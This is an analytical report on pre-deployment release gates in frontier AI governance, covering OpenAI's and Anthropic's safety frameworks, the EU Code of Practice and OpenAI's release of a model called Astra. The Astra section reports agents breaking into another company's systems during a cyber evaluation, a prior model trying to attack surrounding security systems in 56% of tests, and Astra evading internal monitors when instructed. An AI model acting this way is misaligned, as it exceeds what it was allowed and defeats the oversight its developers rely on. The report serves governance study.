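# The pre-deployment go/no-go decision as the single hard gate in frontier AI governance

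## What a release gate is

A release gate is the point at which an AI developer decides whether people outside the company may use a model. The model stays inside the company unless the developer approves its release. The models concerned are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, built by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of those abilities could also help a person make a weapon or break into a network. Several developers have therefore published safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models.

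In the European Union, a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 also bears on the decision. It offers companies that provide the most advanced models a way to meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The part on severe risks is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, "the Code" for short. Independent experts led the drafting, and a company that signs up to it is called a signatory. Companies have an incentive to sign because regulators will presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025).

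### The life of a frontier model

A developer first pretrains a model by running a learning algorithm over a very large collection of text and other data, usually for weeks or months on thousands of chips. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until the model predicts the data well. The pretrained model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use. In post-training, the developer trains it further on example answers, people's ratings and tasks that a computer can score, so that it follows instructions, works with tools and refuses certain requests. Post-training can add considerable skill, so the end of pretraining is a poor time to judge what the finished model will be able to do.

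Internal testing overlaps with both stages. Staff, and sometimes outside specialists, run question sets and practical tasks, attack the model's safeguards (red-teaming), or compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Good testing also requires elicitation, which is technical work to bring out a model's full capabilities, because a clumsy prompt or a missing tool can make a strong model look weak.

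Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, for example to write code or do research. It can start before testing ends, and the company may never release the model. Signatories of the European Commission's Code must describe how they have used a model, including any part it plays in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models.

The developer then releases the model, making it available outside the company. It may put the model into its own chat application, sell access to it over the internet, or publish the parameters for anyone to download. The choice matters because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall downloaded copies. Release can also happen in stages. The Code's examples of safety measures include gradual access, starting with vetted users.

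After release, the developer may train the model further, connect it to new tools or let it use more computation on each answer. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*, the European Commission dates a model's lifecycle from "the start of the large pre-training run" and counts all later development by the same provider as part of it. If a different company modifies the model, the Commission treats that company as a provider only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

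Retirement is the last stage, when the developer ends access to the model. The developer still stores the parameters, though, and a thief could copy them. Under the Code, a signatory therefore keeps protecting the parameters until it securely deletes or publishes them, or until a freely downloadable model surpasses the retired one.

### The four parts of a gate

Gates are an old device in engineering. At the end of each phase of a NASA project, a responsible official called the Decision Authority decides whether the project is ready for the next phase. NASA (2013) calls these key decision points and describes them as gates through which projects must pass. A similar scheme for commercial products dates from the 1980s. Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Model* puts a gate before each of five stages of work, from first concept to launch. The project team presents deliverables known to everyone in advance,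 and senior managers judge the project against criteria and choose go, kill, hold or recycle. A safety gate has the same structure but a different purpose, since Cooper's gates are meant to protect a firm's money and their criteria include the product's expected commercial value.

A gate, then, is a decision point that an activity may not pass unless it meets criteria set in advance and someone with authority to stop it agrees. The definition has four parts:

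1. a decision, to which "no" is a real possible answer;
2. criteria that exist before the results do;
3. a person or body with the authority to stop the activity;
4. an activity that cannot go on without approval, so that when nobody decides, nothing moves.

The criteria need to come first because a developer that has spent heavily on a model and sees a rival about to launch has a strong incentive to judge its test results good enough. According to CSET, the Code's predefined criteria are valuable because they stop a developer from adjusting its level of acceptable risk to suit a particular launch, even though the developer picks that level itself. However, a signatory has until two weeks before the model goes on the market to confirm the safety framework that contains these criteria.

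Several other forms of oversight resemble gates but lack one part or another. A review ends in a judgement that the reviewers cannot enforce. The *Review Team Briefing Note* (2021), guidance from the UK government's Infrastructure and Projects Authority for teams that examine public projects, describes a team's role as "purely advisory". The team may recommend that a project stop but has no authority to stop it. A notification requirement is only a duty to inform. Signatories of the European Commission's Code must give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory arm for these models, access to their safety framework within five business days of confirming it, but this duty does not require them to wait for a reply.

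A licence is a standing permission to carry out an activity under conditions, and it may include gates. The company behind Sizewell C, a nuclear power station in England, obtained a site licence that did not allow it to start nuclear construction. According to The Construction Index's *Sizewell C secures nuclear site licence*, the company must seek the regulator's permission for key later stages of construction and commissioning.

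Continuous monitoring has no fixed decision point. After release, a developer may collect users' complaints, pay outsiders to find flaws and watch public forums for signs of misuse. The model stays in use unless the findings lead somebody to restrict or withdraw it, whereas a gate holds a model back until somebody approves its release.

### What makes a gate hard

A gate is hard if a refusal, or even silence, stops the activity. A clear example is Britain's Licence Condition 20, which governs changes to the design of a nuclear plant under construction. If the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) so specifies, the operator needs its consent to begin a change or to move from one stage of it to the next. ONR must issue a formal document to lift such a hold point, and the operator has to wait for it even with an excellent safety argument.

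An advisory gate can involve the same meeting and paperwork as a hard gate, but the project may go ahead whatever the outcome. Many real arrangements fall between the two. For example, the official who can stop the work may also be responsible for meeting the launch date, or the criteria may be so loose that almost any result meets them.

A gate can be hard without being independent. NASA's Decision Authority is part of the agency, yet a project cannot move on without its approval. An outside authority adds some protection against the insiders' wish to go ahead. Under the Code, the developer determines whether a model's risks are acceptable. The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among them. A company that ignores its own gate may therefore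 face enforcement afterwards, which is a different mechanism from requiring the company to obtain consent before it starts.

### Placing on the market and systemic risk

The EU's rules tie the full risk assessment to a legal event called "placing on the market", which is the first time a company supplies a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business. The definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* include supply free of charge. The event happens only once for each model. A launch confined to the United States is a release, but it does not place the model on the EU market. Use by the developer's own staff does not obviously fit the definition, because nobody outside the company receives anything. For AI systems, which are the finished products that contain models, the Act also uses the term "putting into service", which does include a provider's own use in the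 EU.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exception does not appear to exempt everything before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, once a model qualifies as general-purpose, the duties run from the start of pretraining through to modifications after release.

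Systemic risk is, roughly, the danger of large-scale harm that comes with the abilities of the very strongest models. Legally, the risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on the model. A chatbot that promises one customer the wrong refund does not come near this. CSET lists the four risks that signatories must always assess:

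- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- loss of control;
- offensive use in cyberspace;
- harmful manipulation.

The definition is relative, so the bar rises as the best models improve. The Act also sets a fixed threshold, presuming that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) belongs to the class. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that the fixed threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

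### IEC 61508

Other industries have long had to show that complex electronics are safe, and the general standard for this is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It applies to electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant. IEC (2004), a basic guide, gives the smaller example of a machine whose rotating blade sits under a hinged cover. A hazard analysis might lead to the requirement that lifting the cover by 5 mm cuts the motor and stops the blade within a second. A risk assessment then sets how reliably this must happen, on a scale of four safety integrity levels. The standard's requirements run from first concept to decommissioning. According to the guide, these systems are usually too complex for engineers to test all possible behaviour, a difficulty that testers of AI models also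 face. The analogy is limited because a general-purpose model has no short list of functions to specify, and because much of the worry about it concerns deliberate misuse, on which IEC 61508 offers little guidance. The published text is the second edition, IEC (2010). Voting on the third edition, IEC (2026), closed on November 13, 2026, and its requirements on malevolent action are limited to the analysis of hazards and risks.

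### The claim in three parts

In one sentence, the claim under examination is that frontier AI governance has a single hard gate, and that it stands at release. This runs together three statements that need separate tests:

- (a) Release is the only point that binds.
- (b) Developers gather their safety evidence for that point.
- (c) Risks that arise at other points lack comparable assurance.

Claim (a) is false if, at any other point in a model's life, such as the start of a training run or the first internal use, a developer has set criteria, given someone the authority to stop, and held the activity until that person decides. Both sides can cite the European Commission's Code. Signatories commit to a full risk assessment "at least before placing the model on the market", but they also commit to proceed with development, use and release only if the risks are acceptable.

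Testing (b) requires knowing when developers run their most thorough tests, which version of the model they test, and whose decision the written results are meant to inform. On CSET's reading of the Code, developers go through the full process whenever they face a major deployment decision, such as a first release in the EU or a significant update, and continue lighter evaluations, monitoring and incident tracking throughout.

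The difficult word in (c) is "comparable". Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a risk is acceptable. For a risk that arises in training, in internal use or after an update, assurance is comparable to that at release if somebody has evidence of similar quality, judges it against similarly strict criteria, and lets similarly independent people check the result. Whether a company meets this test does not follow from (a). A company with only one gate might monitor its internal use so closely that it covers the risks there just as well, and a company with a second gate might let every model through it on weak evidence.

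## The release decision in developers' safety frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on who may approve a new model and what evidence that person should have. Both started from capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that the developer defines in advance and tests new models against. The reasoning is that a model without a dangerous ability cannot contribute much to the corresponding harm, however badly its users behave. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI still decides on releases this way. In February 2026, Anthropic moved to periodic reports on the risks of its models as a group and dropped its promise to keep those risks acceptable whatever its competitors did.

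### How OpenAI approves a release

The rules in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) concern only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It adds an ability to the list only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

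OpenAI drew these tests partly from a framework Meta had published, and removed persuasion from the list because it did not meet them. The Code's signatories must also assess harmful manipulation, which OpenAI covers in a separate Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) says this framework explains how its practices align with the Code and with California's frontier AI law.

Each tracked ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger. In biology, for example, it could give a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented danger, such as helping an expert develop a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI must keep a High model under tight security during development and have safeguards against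 misuse before releasing it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

The approval runs in five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests. Each test has a score, fixed beforehand, that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, they use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools.
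2. They put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group decides whether the model has reached a threshold, or asks for deeper work such as laboratory studies or expert red-teaming.
3. If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains.
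4. The Safety Advisory Group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes stronger ones or a more limited release.
5. The CEO, or a person the CEO designates, makes the go/no-go decision.

The group judges whether a model has reached a threshold by weighing its test score, how sound the test was, and any other available evidence. If the model is below both thresholds, the group may recommend no further action, so many releases need only the first report.

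OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, usually for a year at a time, and can decide without waiting for its advice. The CEO may also accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. These arrangements leave the power to stop a release with the CEO, who also answers for the company's commercial results. The board is a limited check because a launch needs the CEO's approval but goes ahead unless the board steps in.

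The criteria are also looser for safeguards than for abilities. OpenAI describes in some detail what a High or Critical model can do, but the safeguards only have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the new attention to misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) inside the company, but objects that the sections on safeguards generally state no level of assurance, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI does tell its staff to choose a measure of effectiveness and a passing level for each safeguard, but they choose these for a particular deployment, when they already know the model and its launch plan.

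OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

### Astra, from threshold to release

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the framework's Critical level of cyber ability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Until then it had rated no model above High for cyber ability. OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and arranged for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model.

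OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, went further and concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when a person gives it only a general goal. OpenAI had published this definition sixteen months earlier, long before it had any results for Astra.

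Much of the evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used another it recalled instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set of 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better on this set than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

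OpenAI's own experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They watched for safety problems and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that broke out of the browser's sandbox. The experts found that the browser build being tested lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which it did in 12 more hours. In the operating system, Astra took at most 12 hours to turn an unknown flaw into a way of gaining higher privileges.

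Irregular, an outside security laboratory, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top difficulty class. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, although it could have used these results to argue for a High rating, especially since its own experts had tested only a browser and an operating system and the definition refers to "many" systems.

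The biological results show how test scores feed into the decision. OpenAI runs four tests for the High threshold, and Astra exceeded the warning level on three of them. It scored 56% on questions about problems in virology experiments, for example, where the warning level was 31%, a figure OpenAI took from the scores of human experts. The exception was a test on repairing published laboratory procedures, where it scored 41% against a warning level of 54%. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution. For the Critical threshold it used four further tests, three of them new, and Astra stayed below the warning level on all four. OpenAI called the levels for the new tests preliminary and set them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, so they are a weaker basis for a "no" than a long-standing standard would be.

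OpenAI had done less to settle in advance what safeguards a Critical model would need. In 2025 it expected to revise the framework before any model became Critical. Its rule was to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) still described the revision as future work. By then the company had set stricter rules for its research computers and paused some of Astra's training, while other work continued under the new controls.

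The September 1 post then set out the standard for the safeguards, which must robustly prevent malicious users from carrying out serious attacks and quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI published this standard in the same post as its verdict that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, though it may have fixed a more exact standard internally before it saw the results. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI applied its definition of a Critical model consistently, but they have little with which to check its verdict on the safeguards.

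The company did publish a good deal of evidence for that verdict. On a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private red-teaming firms tested the safeguards and found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI also built a test based on a July incident in which its agents broke into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation. The test gave models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

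Some findings weighed against release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI went ahead with the release, arguing that the model was less likely to break security rules in the first place. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to withstand any such ability that testers discover, but sets no level of evasion that would block a release.

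The Safeguards Report went to the Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendation informed the leadership's decision. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after first announcing that the model might be Critical.

The release came with conditions. OpenAI planned to offer advanced cybersecurity work first to a small group of testers, and later to organisations and individuals in a vetted-access programme called Daybreak Blue. On tasks that asked for a demonstration attack, Astra completed 2.4% under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also added automatic monitors of the model's tool use, which can pause or stop a task that appears to go beyond what the user authorised. A developer can thus choose a limited "go", giving far fewer people access to the most dangerous abilities than to the model itself.

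### Anthropic's move from thresholds to Risk Reports

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in 2023, and OpenAI's two reports follow its example. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk below acceptable levels.

The change log in Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the older scheme, which had two linked decisions. In the capability decision, Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from each threshold. The policy did not name fixed tests because the most accurate ones changed too often. Anthropic carried out a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms, or after six months of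 accumulated improvements.

If a model reached a threshold, the safeguards decision required Anthropic to show that its protections met a stricter standard. A model for general use had to withstand intensive red-teaming, while access controls and monitoring were enough for internal use and for sufficiently trusted customers.

By early 2026 this arrangement was becoming difficult to sustain. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its AI research threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, although its policy did not yet require one. Two weeks later it replaced the policy.

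The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. Its central document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each release. The report covers all released models. It also covers models used only inside the company if they could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in an earlier report. At a minimum, these include any internal model that does large-scale research without human direction.

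Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* presents much of its misalignment analysis as a chain of claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Later claims concern the harm the models might cause if they were misaligned and the measures that would limit it. This structure resembles a safety case more than a set of test results with a pass mark.

Specialists at Anthropic draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for development and release may proceed. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. If the case for proceeding relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to risks other companies already create, the board and the trust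 must also approve the report. Anthropic has a stronger check than OpenAI in those cases, because its board must give approval before the company proceeds.

Anthropic still publishes a system card when it releases a new model. When the new model is significantly more capable than those it has publicly analysed, it must also publish an analysis of the model's risks. For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of recognising this. If it starts using such a model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Because this review happens after the model is in use, it may improve later decisions but cannot hold back that model.

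The three designs compare as follows:

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the main assessment is due | Before each deployment that the framework covers | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements | Every three to six months |
| What follows when a model reaches a threshold | Safeguards before release (High) or also during development (Critical) | Adequate safeguards, or no training or deployment | Planned protections and a published analysis; a mandatory delay only in certain competitive situations |
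| How competitors' conduct matters | It can lower the safeguards required | It did not matter, by Anthropic's later account | It can require a delay or help to justify going ahead |

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise, and what critics say

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on every leading developer. If one company paused to build better protections while the others carried on, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found lists of required controls for future models too rigid, and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make.

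The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that once AI can automate most AI research, a developer should have a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

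Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have such arguments, it will delay until it matches them. The most likely case falls between these two, a close race in which some companies are careful and others are not. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

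Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the original idea, explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to make companies work urgently on protections. A rule that forbids training a model until certain protections exist gives everyone in the company a reason to finish them. The new policy is meant to keep this pressure through a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals against which Anthropic grades itself. Anthropic can still release a model after missing a goal, though missing one is embarrassing.

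Critics object above all that Anthropic broke its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that people had relied on the earlier promises in making important decisions. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled that Anthropic employees had described the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The argument about competition does not rebut this complaint. It suggests that a lone pause might do little good, but the possibility that competitors would not pause was not new in 2026. Outsiders can place little reliance on a commitment that a company withdraws when it becomes burdensome, even if the withdrawal is sensible.

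The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, was more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It found the Risk Reports and the roadmap valuable for transparency, although they rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. It worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it preferred honesty about the constraints to promises that a company would not keep. This is a fair defence of the new policy's candour, but in making it GovAI also concedes that Anthropic might not have kept to the old gate when it mattered.

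A decision in November 2026 illustrates the change. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated AI research. It is met if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice its earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of automation. Anthropic had revised this definition in April and again in July, and said it was difficult to apply.

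According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic disclosed on November 10 that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Under version 3.4, however, a finding that a model has crossed this threshold would not automatically stop its release. It would commit Anthropic to further protections and, if the public Risk Report omitted important information, to an outside review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the company's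 July models had crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

### How far the claim fits these two companies

Claim (a), that release is the only binding point, is false of OpenAI's written rules. A model with High cyber ability needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, and a Critical model needs protections while it is still in development. The framework also covers important agents that OpenAI uses only internally. With Astra, the company introduced alignment tests that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before more staff received access. This process comes close to a second gate, but OpenAI has given much less detail about who makes this decision, and by what criteria, than it has for a release.

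Anthropic's current policy fits claim (a) badly for a different reason. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer can stop development as well as release, but the policy sets few conditions in advance that would oblige them to do so. The firmest is a promise to maintain or improve existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. For the other dangers, Anthropic mostly promises analysis, disclosure and a decision by named people. A release still needs somebody's approval, but the policy mostly lacks the preset criteria that a gate requires.

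Claim (b), that developers gather their safety evidence for the release, describes OpenAI well. Staff must finish the Capabilities Report before a deployment. They write the Safeguards Report about a particular deployment, and the public version appears at launch. Astra is a partial exception, because OpenAI collected evidence about its internal safeguards weeks earlier in case of a Critical rating.

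For Anthropic, claim (b) is now only half true. The company still publishes system cards when it releases models, but its fullest argument about risk appears in Risk Reports, which come out on a regular schedule and describe its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released shortly after one Risk Report may wait months to be covered in the next, with a shorter analysis in the meantime if it is significantly more capable. The policy does not replace legal duties, which Anthropic handles in separate documents, and a signatory of the Code must still complete its assessment before putting a model on the market, regardless of when its own reports are due.

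## Acceptable risk and the Model Report in the EU Code of Practice

OpenAI and Anthropic write their own safety frameworks and can change them when they choose. By signing the EU Code of Practice, both also promised the European Commission to include certain elements in their frameworks, to assess each model fully before placing it on the EU market, and to report their reasons for going ahead. But the Code lets the companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

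### The framework and the full assessment

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of the chapter on severe risks in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter sets out a signatory's duties in ten commitments, most of them divided into numbered measures. The first duty is to write a safety framework that states the company's criteria for acceptable risk, the safeguards it would need as its models become more dangerous, and who is responsible for managing the risk. The company must also forecast when one of its models will exceed the highest risk level any of them has reached so far, and disclose whether outsiders such as governments influence its decisions to proceed.

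The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model belongs to the systemic-risk class. The second deadline may fall much earlier. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, providers must give this notice when they know they are developing such a model. A company's criteria may therefore exist while the model is still in training.

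Under the Code, assessment continues through the model's whole lifecycle, mostly in a light form. The company runs quick evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its framework. A trigger might be a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development, wider access for users or a new tool. These evaluations do not have to meet the Code's quality standards. If they turn up something worrying, or if a serious incident occurs, the company looks more closely or begins a full assessment, which has four steps:

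1. *Identify.* The company considers possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decides which of them are systemic. It always includes the four risks that the Code specifies, among them cyber offence. For each risk it writes scenarios in which harm could come about.
2. *Analyse.* It gathers background information, such as incident records and research on similar models. It tests the model, traces the paths that could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate".
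3. *Decide.* It compares each risk, and the overall risk, with the criteria in its framework.
4. *Mitigate and repeat.* If the risks are not acceptable, it adds safeguards or stronger security and returns to the first step.

The tests in a full assessment have to be scientifically rigorous. They should measure what they are meant to measure, their results should carry over to real use, and other researchers should be able to reproduce them. Testers must draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as the attackers in the company's scenarios could. Independent outside evaluators usually have to take part. Samwald and colleagues give 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. OpenAI released Astra 19 working days after announcing that the model might have reached its Critical threshold, although it had begun some of the testing earlier.

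A signatory must complete a full assessment "at least before placing the model on the market" and again after certain later changes. It may reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies to the model.

### Risk tiers, the safety margin and the rule on proceeding

Measure 4.1 of the Code governs the third step. For each systemic risk, the company defines tiers, which are levels of risk described mainly by what a model can do. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds are similar. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's present level, so that the company always has a next threshold to watch for. For Astra, OpenAI would need to define a higher tier to satisfy the Code, in its Preparedness Framework or elsewhere, because the framework has no cyber threshold above Critical. For risks outside the specified four, a company may use another kind of criterion if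 tiers do not suit the risk.

A model can reach a tier and still pose an acceptable risk. The company must explain how it uses the tiers to judge acceptability and why this method keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case the test missed some of the model's abilities, the model becomes more capable after the test, or attackers get around the safeguards. The Code requires this margin to be "appropriate" but does not set its size.

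Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing a model, making it available on the market or using it only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, before proceeding, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and it may have to withhold the model, limit who can use it, or withdraw it if it is already on the market. The same duties apply if the signatory can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

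Suppose a company defines a tier for cyber offence as the ability to break into a simulated corporate network, from start to finish and without human help, in at least 50% of attempts. It sets a margin of 15 percentage points, so it treats the tier as reached when a model succeeds in 35% of attempts. Ten of those points are included because users of its earlier models found prompts and tools that raised scores by about that much. The other five allow for gains from further training.

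The model breaks into 42 of 100 networks. This is below the tier but above 35%, so the company treats the tier as reached. Chance alone is a reason for caution, because 42 successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 33% to 52%.

At this tier, the company's framework allows a general release only if skilled attackers, working against the safeguards, can get the model to complete a break-in on at most 10% of the networks. With a margin of five points, the working limit is 5%. A red team succeeds on 12 networks out of 100, so the risk is unacceptable and the company must delay the release. The company adds a monitor that suspends suspicious accounts and restricts the most powerful tools to vetted security firms. In a second assessment, the red team succeeds on two networks out of 100. The company determines that the risk is acceptable and releases the model.

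The outcome depends heavily on numbers the company picked. If the margin on the first test had been five points, the company would have treated the tier as reached only at 45%, and it would have released the model, which scored 42%, without the extra safeguards. Scoring rules matter just as much. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) points out that OpenAI counted Astra's refusals in capability tests as successes, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. If 10 of the invented model's 58 failures had been refusals, this rule would have raised its score to 52%, above the tier even without a margin.

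Martino Lena argues that such choices look like technical details but are judgements about which error to prefer. A company has to justify its tiers, but it has wide discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where companies make such judgements. Each company would then state its choice and its reasons at every point. This would make it easier to compare companies and spot an unusually lenient one, but it would not stop a company from being lenient.

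Signatories already face one constraint, because their frameworks must be "state of the art". Samwald and colleagues define this as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what providers accept as best practice. A company would find it hard to defend a margin far smaller than its competitors'. The constraint is weak if all the leading companies choose small margins, because they would then set the standard for one another.

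### One gate or several

Measure 4.2 is the main reason to doubt that the Code has a single gate at release. Its rule on proceeding covers developing and using a model as well as placing it on the market, and the Code's glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. On a literal reading, signatories may not continue to train a model, or let their own staff work with it, unless they have found the risks acceptable. Several other passages support this broad reading. In the preamble, signatories recognise that they should manage risk throughout a model's lifecycle and that the Code's purpose should guide its interpretation. They must protect the parameters of models they have not released. Their reports to the AI Office must explain how they decided to proceed with development, use and release.

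The timing of the requirements supports a narrow reading. A company has to complete the full assessment and send a report only when it is about to place a model on the market, or after certain changes. Before then, it may rely on light evaluations, done when it chooses and without outside evaluators. The practical steps in Measure 4.2 also mainly concern the market: withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. There is no matching instruction to pause a training run or suspend employees' access.

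Neither reading fits the text perfectly. The Code requires a company to base its judgement of acceptability on the identification and analysis of risks, which are the first two steps of the full assessment. On the broad reading, a company would need this judgement before it could continue training, so it would have to do something close to a full assessment much earlier than the Code schedules one. But the narrow reading would leave the words "development" and "use" with almost no effect, and drafters do not normally add words to a central rule without a purpose.

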